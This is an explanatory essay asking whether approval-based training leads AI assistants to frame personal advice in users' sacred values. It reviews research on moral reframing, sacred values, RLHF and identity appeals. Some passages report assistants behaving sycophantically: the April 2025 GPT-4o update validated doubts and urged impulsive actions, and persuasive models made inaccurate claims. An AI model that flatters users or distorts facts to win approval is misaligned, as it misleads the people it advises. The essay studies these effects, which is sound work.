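# Do preference-trained assistants learn to frame advice in users' own sacred values?

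## What does it mean to frame advice in someone's sacred values?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude give people advice about their own lives, and their developers train them partly on human approval. People compare or rate answers, and training makes the better-rated kind of answer more likely. Most people hold a few values, perhaps faith, family duty, country or liberty, that they refuse to weigh against money or convenience. If they approve more of advice that appeals to those values, this training could teach an assistant to frame its advice in religious terms for a believer and in terms of rights for a libertarian. Nobody has yet tested directly whether this happens, but it could affect a lot of advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 6% of conversations with Claude, in a sample from March and April 2026, were requests for personal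 guidance.

### One recommendation, four wordings

Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she should move her father, who has dementia, into a care home. He has twice walked out of the house at night, and she has to sleep. The assistant recommends the move, and could word the recommendation in any of these ways:

- No moral frame: "I'd move him. He needs someone awake at night, and you can't be that person."
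- Filial duty: "I'd move him. He needs someone awake at night, you can't be that person, and finding one is what a daughter owes her father."
- Religious faith: "I'd move him. He needs someone awake at night, you can't be that person, and finding one is a way to honour your father, as God commands."
- Personal autonomy: "I'd move him. He needs someone awake at night, you can't be that person, and how you arrange your life and his care is for you to decide."

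Duty, faith and autonomy correspond roughly to three moral languages that the anthropologist Richard Shweder described after research in Bhubaneswar, India. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) summarizes them as an ethic of community, based on duty, respect and loyalty; an ethic of divinity, based on purity, sanctity and sin; and an ethic of autonomy, based on harm, rights and justice. According to Shweder, people around the world use one or more of the three, so an assistant with users in many countries will encounter all of them, often mixed in one person.

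The four answers all recommend the same thing for the same practical reason. Moving from one to another is a frame shift, which is a change in the values the advice appeals to. A content shift is a change in what the advice recommends, states or leaves out. If the assistant told a woman who had spoken of duty to keep her father at home, and told a woman who had spoken of independence to move him, the content shift would be obvious to anyone who saw both answers. Omissions are harder to catch. The assistant might recommend the move to both women but tell only one of them that a paid night carer would also solve the problem, and neither could tell because neither sees the other's answer.

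Frame and content are not completely separate. Calling the advice "what a daughter owes her father" makes a claim, and people in some families would say it is false because they think duty means caring for him at home. Even a pure frame shift therefore adds one assertion, that the value supports the advice, but it doesn't change the recommendation, the facts or the options.

Value-congruent framing means giving advice in terms of a value the recipient holds, whether or not the recommendation itself changes. It includes moral reframing, the narrower technique that psychologists have studied most. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) defines this technique as presenting a position that a person would not normally support in a way that is consistent with that person's moral values. Its example is an appeal for same-sex marriage that tells conservatives that gay Americans are proud and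 patriotic Americans. The filial-duty answer is moral reframing if the daughter believes that good children never use care homes, but only value-congruent framing if she has already half decided on the move, because then she isn't opposed to it.

### What makes a value sacred

Duty, faith and autonomy can each be an ordinary value or a sacred one. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having "infinite or transcendental significance" that rules out comparing it with ordinary goods or exchanging it for them. Sacred values can be secular as well as religious. The paper's examples include fundamentalists' faith, the social democrat's commitment to racial equality and the radical libertarian's commitment to individual autonomy.

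People show that a value is sacred by how they react to an offer to trade it. Tetlock and colleagues distinguish routine trade-offs, such as money for house cleaning, from taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value against a secular one, and tragic trade-offs, which set one sacred value against another. In one of their experiments, 228 people read one of two versions of a story about a hospital director deciding whether to save a five-year-old boy. In the taboo version, the alternative was to spend the million dollars it would cost on other hospital needs. In the tragic version, it was to save another sick child. When the director deliberated for a long time instead of deciding quickly, readers were more outraged in the taboo version (an average of 4.48 against 3.23 on a seven-point scale) and less outraged in the tragic one (3.18 against 4.37). The researchers' explanation is that some commitments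 forbid even making the comparison, so a parent who calculates what a child is worth in money fails as a parent regardless of the answer.

In the care home case, an assistant that weighs the home's fees against the father's place in the family is proposing a taboo trade-off, and the daughter may take offence even if the arithmetic is sound. If it instead weighs his safety against her promise to keep him at home, it is describing a tragic trade-off, which people respect each other for agonizing over. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with secular violations of sacred values once someone redescribes them as routine or tragic trade-offs. A moral frame can therefore change which choice the user thinks she is making.

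A second line of research uses the name "protected values" for much the same thing. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, propose that these values come from rules about actions, and that people care about their own part in a transaction as well as about its results. In five studies they found that resistance to trade-offs went together with five other properties:

- insensitivity to quantity: a small violation seems as wrong as a large one, so a fortnight of respite care might trouble the daughter as much as a permanent move;
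- agent relativity: the rule binds the person who holds it, so that what matters to her is that *she* should not send him away, even if her brother would do it otherwise;
- a sense of moral obligation;
- anger at the thought of the trade;
- denial that any trade is necessary, through wishful thinking ("we'll manage").

People treat these values as less absolute in practice than they say, though the evidence for that is more modest than it first looks. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) read 50 students a list of 13 situations, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. On average, students answered 57% of the time that no benefit could make the thing acceptable. When the interviewer asked for counterexamples, the students could think of one in about half of the cases where they had ruled out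 any trade, but they changed only about a tenth of those answers. Later experiments in the same paper found that people also relaxed the rule when the harm was small or unlikely, and Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are open to challenge. Tetlock and colleagues concede in a footnote that a community's declaration that a value is infinite is an expressed preference, which its actual choices may contradict. The expressed preference may be what matters for the wording of advice, because someone who rates an answer is reacting to its words and gives up nothing by rating it.

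### Strong preferences and moral foundations

*The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012) suggests that sacred values differ in kind from values that are merely very important. In its experiment, 43 adults read pairs of opposed statements about themselves, from drinking Coke or Pepsi to believing or not believing in God, and picked one from each pair. They could then sell their answers for real money, up to $100 an item, by signing a document that stated the opposite of what they had chosen. On average, participants put 58.6% of their answers up for sale. For most answers, they either asked for $1, the lowest price allowed, or refused to name a price at all. They mostly named a price for preferences such as Coke or Pepsi, but mostly refused to for statements about the sanctity of human life.

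The refusals also lasted. When asked again 6 to 14 months later, participants gave the same response for 96.4% of the items they had declined to sell. They explained 73.2% of those choices in terms of right and wrong, compared with 27.8% for the items they had been willing to sell. The $100 ceiling is a weakness because, as Berns and colleagues acknowledge, some participants may have refused only because the offer was too low. Another limitation is that participants were selling only a signature. Even so, if the items differed only in how important they were to people, we would expect a spread of prices in the middle of the range, and there were few.

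Most research on moral persuasion measures something broader than sacred values. It relies on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (called sanctity in some versions). Graham and colleagues hold that evolution prepared human minds to learn norms of these five kinds, and that cultures build different moralities on them. They call the list provisional and mention liberty as a possible sixth. The theory describes what kinds of things people moralize, but not whether a given person would refuse to trade them away.

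The usual instrument, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, does not settle this either. The Polish version in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* has 30 items. Half ask how relevant a concern is to the person's moral judgments, and half ask how much she agrees with opinions, such as that people should stay loyal to relatives who have done wrong. A woman could agree strongly with that opinion and still choose the care home because it is cheaper. Baron and Leshner say more generally that when questionnaires ask people to rate their guiding principles, the answers have no clear implications about trade-offs.

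Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, measured how relevant people found each foundation in one study and how they reacted to taboo trade-offs in another. Broadly, in both studies, liberals relied more on care and fairness, while conservatives drew on all five foundations more evenly. That is some reason to think the measures overlap. But Di Battista, Pivetti and colleagues (2020), in *Omission and Compromise*, describe an earlier Italian study in which centrist voters scored unexpectedly high on the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale but not on the ordinary questionnaire. The sacredness scale asks how much money a person would want for acts such as kicking a dog hard in the head. When Di Battista and colleagues tried it on 23 Italian students, the students objected that some items described crimes or plain cruelty more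 than moral concerns.

Many persuasion studies match messages to political camps rather than to individuals. Feinberg and Willer report that most work on moral reframing has tried to win liberals and conservatives over to each other's policies. To apply such a result to the daughter's case, one has to assume that her politics predict her attachment to family loyalty, and that she holds family loyalty sacred. Both assumptions may be true, but the studies do not establish either.

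### How an assistant learns from approval

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of how a company turns a language model into an assistant. Newer training methods add a good deal to it, but its basic steps are still the easiest way to see where approval enters the process.

The process starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. The resulting base model can continue a document but has not been trained as an assistant. The next step is supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues, then at OpenAI, hired 40 contractors to write good answers to users' requests and trained the model to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. The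 team used these rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that scores an answer by predicting how well the contractors would like it. In the last step, optimization, the assistant answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Preference training refers to the part of the procedure that begins with the comparisons. No person labels the answers in the last step. If the contractors had a taste they never put into words, and the reward model learned to predict it, optimization would reward that taste too. The whole procedure can have a large effect. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters. Ouyang and colleagues say the model learned to satisfy the stated preferences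 of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than "human values" in general.

Current training combines approval with other criteria, so the influence of approval depends on how much weight it gets. The considerations listed in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written specification, and whether users like them. In Anthropic's training on relationship advice, a model produces two answers to an invented scenario, and another copy of the model grades them against a written constitution. That grader has no family or religion of its own for an answer to appeal to, though its training could still have led it to favor certain wordings.

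That weight went up in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, whose training had included an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By OpenAI's account, the model became noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing the update within days. Sycophancy means agreeing with or validating a user where correction or qualification is called for. The updated model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI thinks the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it.

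Value-congruent framing is different from sycophancy, though the two can occur together. An assistant that tells the daughter to move her father because God commands her to honour him may be telling her what she did not want to hear. Anthropic's automatic test for sycophancy checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position under challenge, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly, and the faith-framed answer could meet all four criteria. The test found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The spirituality figure is suggestive because sacred values are likely to be common in those conversations, but it measures deference and gives little evidence about whose values the wording appealed to. Value-congruent framing is closer to perspective sycophancy, in which an assistant excessively mirrors a user's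 viewpoint in how it presents information, even without openly agreeing.

An assistant can only match a value it has some sign of. The daughter might give that sign in her question, by mentioning that she has prayed about the decision. It may also come from persistent memory, information about a user that an assistant keeps from earlier conversations and uses in later ones. One common form is a memory profile, a short summary of the user placed before the new question. If she asked last month for help with a reading for her church, the profile might mention her faith, and the model would receive that information with her question about care homes even if the question didn't mention religion.

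### Four links, and what training rewards

For preference training to teach assistants to advise people in terms of their own sacred values, four things have to be true:

1. The assistant can infer what a user values, from the conversation or from memory.
2. Raters prefer answers whose moral frame matches the relevant values.
3. Training carries that preference into the assistant and amplifies it.
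4. The habit appears in deployment, when ordinary users ask for advice.

No known study tests all four together, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. If a study showed that a deployed assistant speaks of God to believers and of rights to libertarians, it would confirm the pattern but not that approval during preference training caused it. The base model might have learned the pattern from the many letters, sermons and advice columns in its training data, in which people address others in terms they share. Attributing the pattern to preference training would require comparing the model before and after that training.

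The claim about raters also leaves unclear whose values the frame has to match. In the procedure of Ouyang and colleagues, contractors judged answers to prompts that mostly came from other people. A secular contractor reading the daughter's question might mark the faith-framed answer down, or mark it up because it suits her. Training would teach an assistant to adapt only if contractors did the latter; otherwise it would push answers to every user toward the contractors' own moral language. With thumbs-up ratings, this ambiguity disappears because the rater and the recipient are the same person. User feedback therefore seems more likely to teach assistants to match users' values, at least where companies train on it.

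Pleasing a rater is also different from persuading a user. Moral reframing studies mostly measure whether people change their attitudes, or sometimes whether they sign a petition or give money. Basic preference training rewards a favourable rating. The daughter may dislike the blunt, unframed answer but follow it anyway, or she may find the duty-framed answer kind and wise but still keep her father at home. Researchers cannot tell from chat logs which of these happened, and Anthropic notes that transcripts cannot be used to determine whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

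Still, there are reasons to expect such framing to affect ratings. Feinberg and Willer suggest that a message in the audience's own moral terms may feel familiar and easy to take in, and may make its source seem like a member of their group. Either effect could plausibly raise a rating even if the argument persuades no one. The opposite is also possible, because people guard sacred values against misuse, and some believers may not want to hear the commandments from a commercial chatbot. The persuasion studies cannot substitute for data on ratings. If the daughter presses thumbs-up, the company receives the same signal whether she then keeps her father at home or books him a room.

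## Does speaking in a listener's moral values change minds?

Framing an argument in a listener's moral values sometimes changes minds, but usually only a little. In early experiments on moral reframing, with a few hundred people each, arguments that appealed to liberals' and conservatives' own moral values moved them noticeably toward positions they normally reject. Larger and stricter tests since then have mostly found small effects or none, and one research team found that appealing to the wrong value can backfire. All these studies measure persuasion, so they give only indirect evidence on the second of the four links, which is whether raters prefer answers whose moral frame matches their values. They are still useful there because a few also recorded what readers thought of the message itself.

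### Purity, patriotism and the early experiments

Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, asked why American conservatives worry less than liberals about the environment. Part of the answer seemed to be that conservatives don't see it as a moral matter. In one study, liberals rated a man who threw away a plastic bottle as less moral than a man who recycled it (3.59 against 4.54 on a six-point scale), while conservatives rated the two about the same. The researchers suspected that the language of the debate contributed to this difference. Coders scored 51 persuasive videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces and found that both relied mostly on moral concerns about harm and care, which liberals endorse more strongly than conservatives do.

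To test whether other language would work better, they recruited 308 people through Craigslist and randomly gave each one of three texts. One described the destruction people were causing and urged readers to care for and protect the environment. Another described how contaminated the environment had become and urged readers to clean and purify it, with lines such as "We should regard the pollution of the places we live in to be disgusting." The third was about the history of neckties.

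Conservatives who read the purity text scored 0.60 points higher on environmental attitudes than conservatives who read the harm text, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. Their belief in global warming was also higher, by 0.64 and 0.42 points respectively. They supported environmental laws more than both groups too, though the 0.29-point difference from the neckties group could have been due to chance. Liberals' environmental attitudes were much the same whichever text they read. Among readers of the purity text, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the environmental attitudes of liberals and conservatives.

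The sample and the materials both make this result harder to interpret. The sample leaned liberal, with an average of 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). The figures for "conservatives" are estimates for someone one standard deviation above that average, at about 4.4, which is barely to the right of the midpoint. The two environmental texts also showed different problems. The purity text came with pictures of smog over a city, a person drinking contaminated water and a forest covered in garbage, while the harm text came with tree stumps, a barren reef and cracked earth. The experiment therefore varied the content as much as the moral framing. Dirty drinking water might make people worry about their health whatever they hold sacred, though liberals saw the same picture and it didn't change their attitudes.

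In 2015 the same two researchers published six more studies, which applied the idea to issues other than the environment and tested it on liberals as well. In the four studies on persuasion, participants read a short article and then gave their opinions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Position argued for | Reframed argument | Comparison text | Gain among the people it was aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal health care (258 people) | Purity: uninsured people mean more unclean, infected and diseased Americans | Fairness: health coverage is a basic right | Conservatives: 0.26 for universal health care, 0.38 for the Affordable Care Act |
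| High military spending (306 people) | Fairness: the military helps disadvantaged people overcome poverty and inequality | Loyalty and authority: the military unites the country and keeps it the greatest in the world | Liberals: 0.52 |
| Same-sex marriage (261 people) | Loyalty: same-sex couples are proud and patriotic Americans | Fairness: all citizens deserve equal treatment | Conservatives: 0.58 |
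| English as the official language (278 people) | Fairness: it would help immigrants avoid discrimination | The history of neckties | Liberals: 0.42 |

Every gain except the 0.26 was statistically significant. The same-sex marriage experiment had a third group, who read about the history of skiing. Conservatives who read the loyalty article were 0.52 points more supportive than those who read about skiing, so the loyalty argument raised support, and its advantage over the fairness argument did not come only from the fairness argument putting conservatives off.

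The experiment on official English is the most informative of the four because the researchers measured participants' moral values rather than relying on political labels alone. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to work out how much weight each person put on fairness relative to the other foundations. The fairness article raised support by 0.48 points among people who gave fairness a lot of weight and had no detectable effect on people who gave it little. This is good evidence that matching an argument to the listener's moral values matters in general, though not that it matters for sacred values in particular.

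In the military spending experiment, liberals who read the fairness article were more likely to believe that the military reduces inequality, and this belief statistically accounted for their greater support for military spending. Once the researchers took the belief into account, the novelty of the argument did not explain the shift. This suggests that the frame persuaded people largely by convincing them that the value supports the position. In the care home case, telling the daughter that she owes it to her father to find round-the-clock care would persuade her only if she came to believe it.

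Readers in the same experiment also rated how convincing and persuasive the article was. Liberals rated the fairness article 0.93 points higher than the loyalty and authority article, but their support for military spending differed by only 0.52 points. The comparison is rough because the two scales measure different things, and rating an article as persuasive is not the same as pressing thumbs-up. Still, it suggests that a matching frame can improve people's opinion of an argument more than it changes their opinion of the issue, and an assistant trained on approval learns from their opinion of the argument.

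### People rarely do this on their own

The other two studies from 2015 looked at whether people reframe their arguments without being prompted. The researchers asked 93 liberals who supported same-sex marriage to write a few sentences that would convince conservatives who opposed it, and offered effective writers a chance at a $50 bonus. Coders found that 74% appealed to care or fairness and only 9% to loyalty, authority or purity. About a third wrote something that contradicted conservative morality, such as that the reader's religion should play no part in the country's laws. Conservatives did no better. Of the 84 who wrote to liberals in favor of making English the official language, 70% argued from conservative values and 8% from liberal ones.

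People are better at recognizing an argument that fits their opponents' values than at writing one. In a follow-up, liberals and conservatives each read two ready-made arguments for their own side, and 64% of the liberals and 85% of the conservatives picked the reframed one as more likely to persuade opponents. A few of those who picked it still would not have sent it. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla attribute such reluctance among American liberals to concerns about integrity.

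This difference between writing and recognizing could affect how assistants learn. Supervised fine-tuning uses answers people write, which mostly reflect their own values, whereas preference training only needs people to choose between existing answers. If raters favor the better-matched answer, preference training could teach assistants to match values when supervised fine-tuning would not. The follow-up doesn't establish that raters would do this, because its participants judged which argument would work on their opponents, not which one they liked best themselves.

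### Larger and stricter tests

In most of the early experiments, the reframed text and the text it was compared with made different arguments. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023) came much closer to testing a change of frame alone. The paper uses "binding morals" to mean loyalty, authority and purity. All participants read a short message saying that it is important to protect the natural environment and that steps such as recycling and driving less make a big difference. A control group read only this message. Each of three other groups read a version that also presented environmental protection as a sign of loyalty to the country, as respect for advice from authority, or as keeping nature pure. Most readers in a pilot study could tell which moral concern each version expressed.

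The researchers registered their predictions and analysis in advance, analyzed answers from 705 American adults, and found that none of the frames helped. In the control group, each step toward the conservative end of the seven-point political scale was associated with a drop of 0.15 points in people's intentions to do things like composting or using reusable bags. To close the gap between liberals and conservatives, as the purity text had done for attitudes in 2013, a frame would have to raise this slope of −0.15 to zero. The purity frame changed the slope by −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.08), so even at the top of that interval it would have closed only about half the gap. The frames also did not make conservatives more willing to receive information about protecting the environment.

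Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their frames may have been too weak. Each consisted of a few phrases about a single value, and the control message included the phrase "the places we live in", which some readers might have taken as an appeal to loyalty. Only about 30% of the participants were conservatives. These are fair points, but an assistant that adds a clause about duty or faith to advice it would have given anyway is also framing lightly, so this experiment is more relevant to it than one that used a whole opinion piece about pollution.

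The evidence is mixed on whether combining several values works where a single one does not. Wolsko, Ariceaga and Seiden (2016), in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, combined loyalty, authority and purity in one environmental appeal, with phrases such as "Take pride in the American tradition of performing one's civic duty". Compared with an appeal based on care and fairness, it narrowed the political divide in conservation intentions, climate attitudes and donations. But when Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, repeated this work with a preregistered plan, appeals to conservative values did not bridge the divide in attitudes or intentions in either of their two studies. Kim and colleagues mention that an unpublished attempt by Crawford in 2018 also failed.

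Some of the evidence is more favorable. *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) partially replicated the 2013 experiment with 699 Turkish speakers. In Norway, *Can moral framing reduce climate change polarization?* tested several moral frames for climate policy on 3,868 people. People who put most weight on loyalty, authority and purity tended to disagree with every appeal except one, which stressed national interests and respect for local communities. They agreed strongly with that one, and opinion about it was less polarized. Yet reading morally framed appeals didn't change people's broader attitudes to climate change. The liberals who read about the military had also responded to the message more than they changed their minds.

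The results of two recent megastudies, experiments that test many messages on the same outcomes, seem at first to conflict. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. The effects differed little between Democrats and Republicans. This is a problem for the theory behind moral reframing, because a message that works by fitting one side's values should work noticeably better on that side.

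A purity appeal worked better in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026). Some of the 31,324 participants read that America's "sacred natural monuments" must be preserved from what was tainting them, then wrote about whether the country's natural world should be kept pure. This raised financial support for climate action, measured by real donations and willingness to leave banks that invest in fossil fuels, by 6 percentage points compared with no intervention. Among Republicans the gain was 7 points, the largest from any intervention on this measure. A different appeal, presenting environmental protection as patriotic, was the most effective at getting people to write to their political representatives.

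These are impressive results on behavior that requires people to give something up, but they don't isolate the effect of the moral frame. The comparison group read nothing, so the gain includes the effect of simply being asked to think about climate change. Participants also had to put the idea into their own words, which is more demanding than reading a paragraph. Voelkel and colleagues attribute their small effects partly to the limits of short messages, and the writing task may be one reason the two megastudies differ on donations.

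### Why the results disagree

How much a matched message helps depends largely on what it is compared with. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 experiments, with more than 206,000 participants, on motivational matching. This technique fits a message to a person's goals, needs or values, so it is broader than moral reframing. For example, an appeal for volunteers might stress networking to one person and helping society to another. On average, matching improved persuasion by r = .20, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations between groups.

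The size of the advantage varied with the comparison. Suppose the daughter deciding about a care home puts family duty first. A message framed in terms of duty could compete with:

- a message that conflicts with her value, such as "you don't owe him anything" (average advantage of the matched message: r = .30);
- a message that neither fits nor offends it, such as praise for the home's cooking (r = .19);
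- a generic message that everyone receives (r = .17).

These averages come from different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed. Still, they suggest that part of the apparent benefit of a matching frame is actually the damage done by a clashing one. There is a hint of this in the 2013 experiment, where conservatives who read the harm text scored about 0.2 points lower than those who read about neckties. That difference is a third of the gap between the harm and purity texts, although Feinberg and Willer report no test of it. For an assistant, avoiding an offensive frame may matter about as much as finding a matching one, and plain advice with no moral frame also avoids the offense.

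An advantage of r = .17 over generic messages is still larger than the recent megastudies suggest. Selective publication could explain some of the difference. The meta-analysis covers work up to December 2018, before the failed replications appeared. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found little sign of publication bias in simple comparisons between messages. But among tests of whether a message works better for one kind of person than another, suspiciously many results had only just reached statistical significance. Research on moral reframing usually relies on such tests, because the theory predicts different effects on liberals and conservatives. Even without correcting for bias, the researchers found so much variation between studies that a new experiment on matching could easily show no benefit or a negative effect.

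Another explanation is that many experimenters guessed at people's values, mostly from their political identity, and often guessed wrong. Graham, Haidt and Nosek found that conservatives draw on all five moral foundations fairly evenly, so a message about harm should suit them about as well as one about purity. Matching values does not by itself explain why the purity text did so much better in 2013, but the vivid pictures of contamination might.

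In three experiments with 3,455 people, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, tested whether a person's politics reveal their top moral value. Most of the conservatives, like most of the liberals, put care and compassion first, so a purity message chosen for conservatives would not appeal to the top value of most of them. Climate messages matched to each person's actual top value modestly increased concern about climate change, support for climate policy and similar outcomes across the political spectrum. Messages based on a wrong assumption about a person's top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

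If that holds up, an experiment that assigns frames by party would give some people a good match and others a bad one, and the gains and losses would partly cancel. Assistants would also have more to gain from moral framing than political campaigns do, and could go wrong in a more personal way. A campaign often knows little more than how someone votes, whereas an assistant may know what a user said a minute ago. In their 2019 review, Feinberg and Willer describe a field experiment by Kalla, Levine and Broockman in which door-to-door canvassers first drew out a resident's moral values in conversation. Their arguments for abortion rights were persuasive when they then appealed to a value the resident had expressed. An assistant could do the same whenever a user explains why a decision troubles her, but it could also mistake a passing remark for a conviction. The daughter who asked for help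 with a church reading may have been doing a favor for a friend, in which case advice about what God commands would strike her as odd or presumptuous.

Who is speaking may also matter. According to Feinberg and Willer's review, conservatives in experiments by Wolsko and colleagues were persuaded largely because they thought the message came from another conservative. People who know they are talking to a chatbot are unlikely to see it as a fellow believer or patriot. But the review also reports that conservatives supported a Democratic presidential candidate more when he spoke of patriotism and respect for tradition than when he spoke of social justice, even though they knew his party. So belonging to the listener's group probably helps, but it isn't essential.

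Matching an argument to a listener's moral values seems to help a little when the communicator knows those values and gives a believable reason why they support the position. The early experiments probably overstated the effect. Adding a few phrases about loyalty or piety because of someone's politics appears to achieve very little.

### When a language model does the persuading

Language models remove one practical obstacle to matching because they can easily write a different message for every reader. But when a model's tailored message changes someone's mind, the match is not necessarily the reason.

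But models also write clear and well-organized arguments, which might have persuaded the reader just as much without appealing to her values. An experiment can separate these two effects only if some participants read arguments from the same model that aren't matched to their values.

In three experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025, *Science*) had language models argue for positions on hundreds of political issues in live conversations. They sometimes told the model only to be persuasive, and sometimes also gave it a strategy, such as telling stories, moral reframing, or filling the conversation with facts and evidence. Facts and evidence worked best and were 27% more persuasive than the basic instruction. Moral reframing did worse than the basic instruction. The researchers tested personalization separately, by giving models information about the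 person they were talking to or training them to use it, and this added less than one percentage point on average.

These experiments are far larger than any others on the subject, and they are strong evidence against the idea that moral matching is an AI system's best tool for changing minds. They do not rule out a smaller role for it. A model told to reframe everything morally may leave out facts it would otherwise have used, so reframing could have lost because it displaced better arguments. The daughter's assistant can keep the practical reason, that her father needs someone awake at night, and add a few words about duty. The experiments did not compare the same facts with and without a moral frame. Kim and colleagues made that comparison with human-written messages and found no benefit from the moral frame.

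Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The most effective strategy, filling messages with facts, changed the content of what the models said, and some of that content was false. This evidence suggests that a company that rewarded its models for changing people's minds would be more likely to get models that pile up doubtful facts than models that talk about God or family honor.

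Moral framing could affect approval differently from persuasion. Participants in these conversations reported their views on a political issue, whereas a rater judges the answer. The liberals who read about the military and the Norwegians who read about national interests both responded more to the message than to the cause. A frame that barely makes an argument more persuasive could still make people like the argument more, and preference training would then reward that frame.

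## What do appeals to identity and to the sacred do?

People who learn where their own group stands on a question often change their opinion to match. Describing them as a certain kind of person seems to have almost no effect on their behavior. Appeals to the sacred can affect how people decide as well as what they think, because someone who sees a sacred value at stake may respond to a better offer with anger. Researchers have studied these effects mostly in politics and armed conflict, measuring attitudes, votes and willingness to compromise. They did not ask anyone to rate advice, so their evidence on the second link, raters' preferences, is again indirect. It is more useful for judging how value-matched advice would affect users if assistants gave it.

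### Where your group stands

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen asked 79 American students with firm political views to read an invented news report about a state welfare plan. Some read about a plan more generous than any real one, with nearly $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. Others read about a plan harsher than any real one, which paid $250 a month for at most a year and a half. In each report, the plan had the support of either 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans, or the reverse.

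The students followed their party. Liberals rated the plan 5.46 on a seven-point scale when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Republicans did. Conservatives rated it 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Democrats did. Neither group showed an overall preference for the generous or the harsh version. In a second experiment, liberals who were told nothing about the parties' positions preferred the generous plan (4.75 against 3.31). Liberals who were told the parties' positions preferred a harsh plan backed by Democrats to a generous one backed by Republicans (5.00 against 3.20).

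Careless reading does not seem to be the reason. In a third experiment, conservatives saw both plans side by side, and those who knew the parties' positions still preferred the generous plan that Republicans supported. They said they had read as closely as those who didn't know the positions, and they remembered about as many details.

A fourth experiment helps explain these results. It described a job-training program for people on welfare, which liberal students usually like. When the report said that Democrats opposed the program, liberal readers thought more about its harsh features, such as menial work, and less about its generous ones, such as good wages. They also saw different moral values at stake. Among those told nothing about the parties' positions, 76% wrote an editorial in favor of the program, while 71% of those who thought Democrats opposed it wrote one against. A person who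 learns her group's position may therefore come up with the moral framing herself. If an assistant told the daughter deciding about a care home that families in her church often choose one, she might work out on her own why that counts as doing her duty.

In the first experiment, the students rated their party's influence on them at 3.25 out of 7, far below that of the plan's details (5.71). If people who compare AI answers are equally unaware of their group's influence, asking them why they preferred an answer won't reveal whether an appeal to their group was the reason.

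Most people would probably show smaller effects than these, since Cohen chose strong partisans and tested only a few dozen at a time. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes newer work by Ryan McKay and a colleague, who found that people rely less on party cues when they have clear information about a policy, though urging them to think harder made no measurable difference. Cohen's students had clear information and followed their party anyway, perhaps because they were so committed to it. Cohen also expected group influence to be weak on issues whose moral meaning people have already settled, such as abortion. A daughter who grew up hearing that good children never put their parents in care homes might be just as hard to sway.

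In a follow-up, Cohen removed the politicians' quotes that had accompanied the percentages, and the party's position alone still shifted liberals' ratings by 1.13 points. This suggests that much of the effect comes from the information about where the party stands. The sentence about families in the daughter's church also gives information, so it shifts the content as well as the frame, and it could be false.

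### Being a voter and voting

Other identity appeals invoke an identity people value without describing what a group thinks. In *Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self*, Bryan, Walton and colleagues (2011) gave people ten survey questions about an upcoming election. One version asked how important it was to them "to be a voter" and the other how important it was "to vote". The researchers thought that people try to live up to identities they value, and that the noun presents voting as a way to be a certain kind of person. Among 88 Californians in the 2008 presidential election, 95.5% of the noun group voted, compared with 81.8% of the verb group. Among 214 people in New Jersey's 2009 election for governor, the figures were 89.9% and 79.0%.

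By comparison, a piece of nonpartisan mail raises turnout by about half a percentage point, as Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) note in *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior*. They asked 4,468 registered voters the same two sets of questions by telephone before the 2014 primaries in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee. Turnout was 30.1% in the noun group and 31.1% in the verb group. Compared with a call about grocery shopping, the noun questions raised turnout by 0.9 points, which could be chance. A much shorter reminder, which mentioned that many people in the state would probably vote, raised it by 2.1 points.

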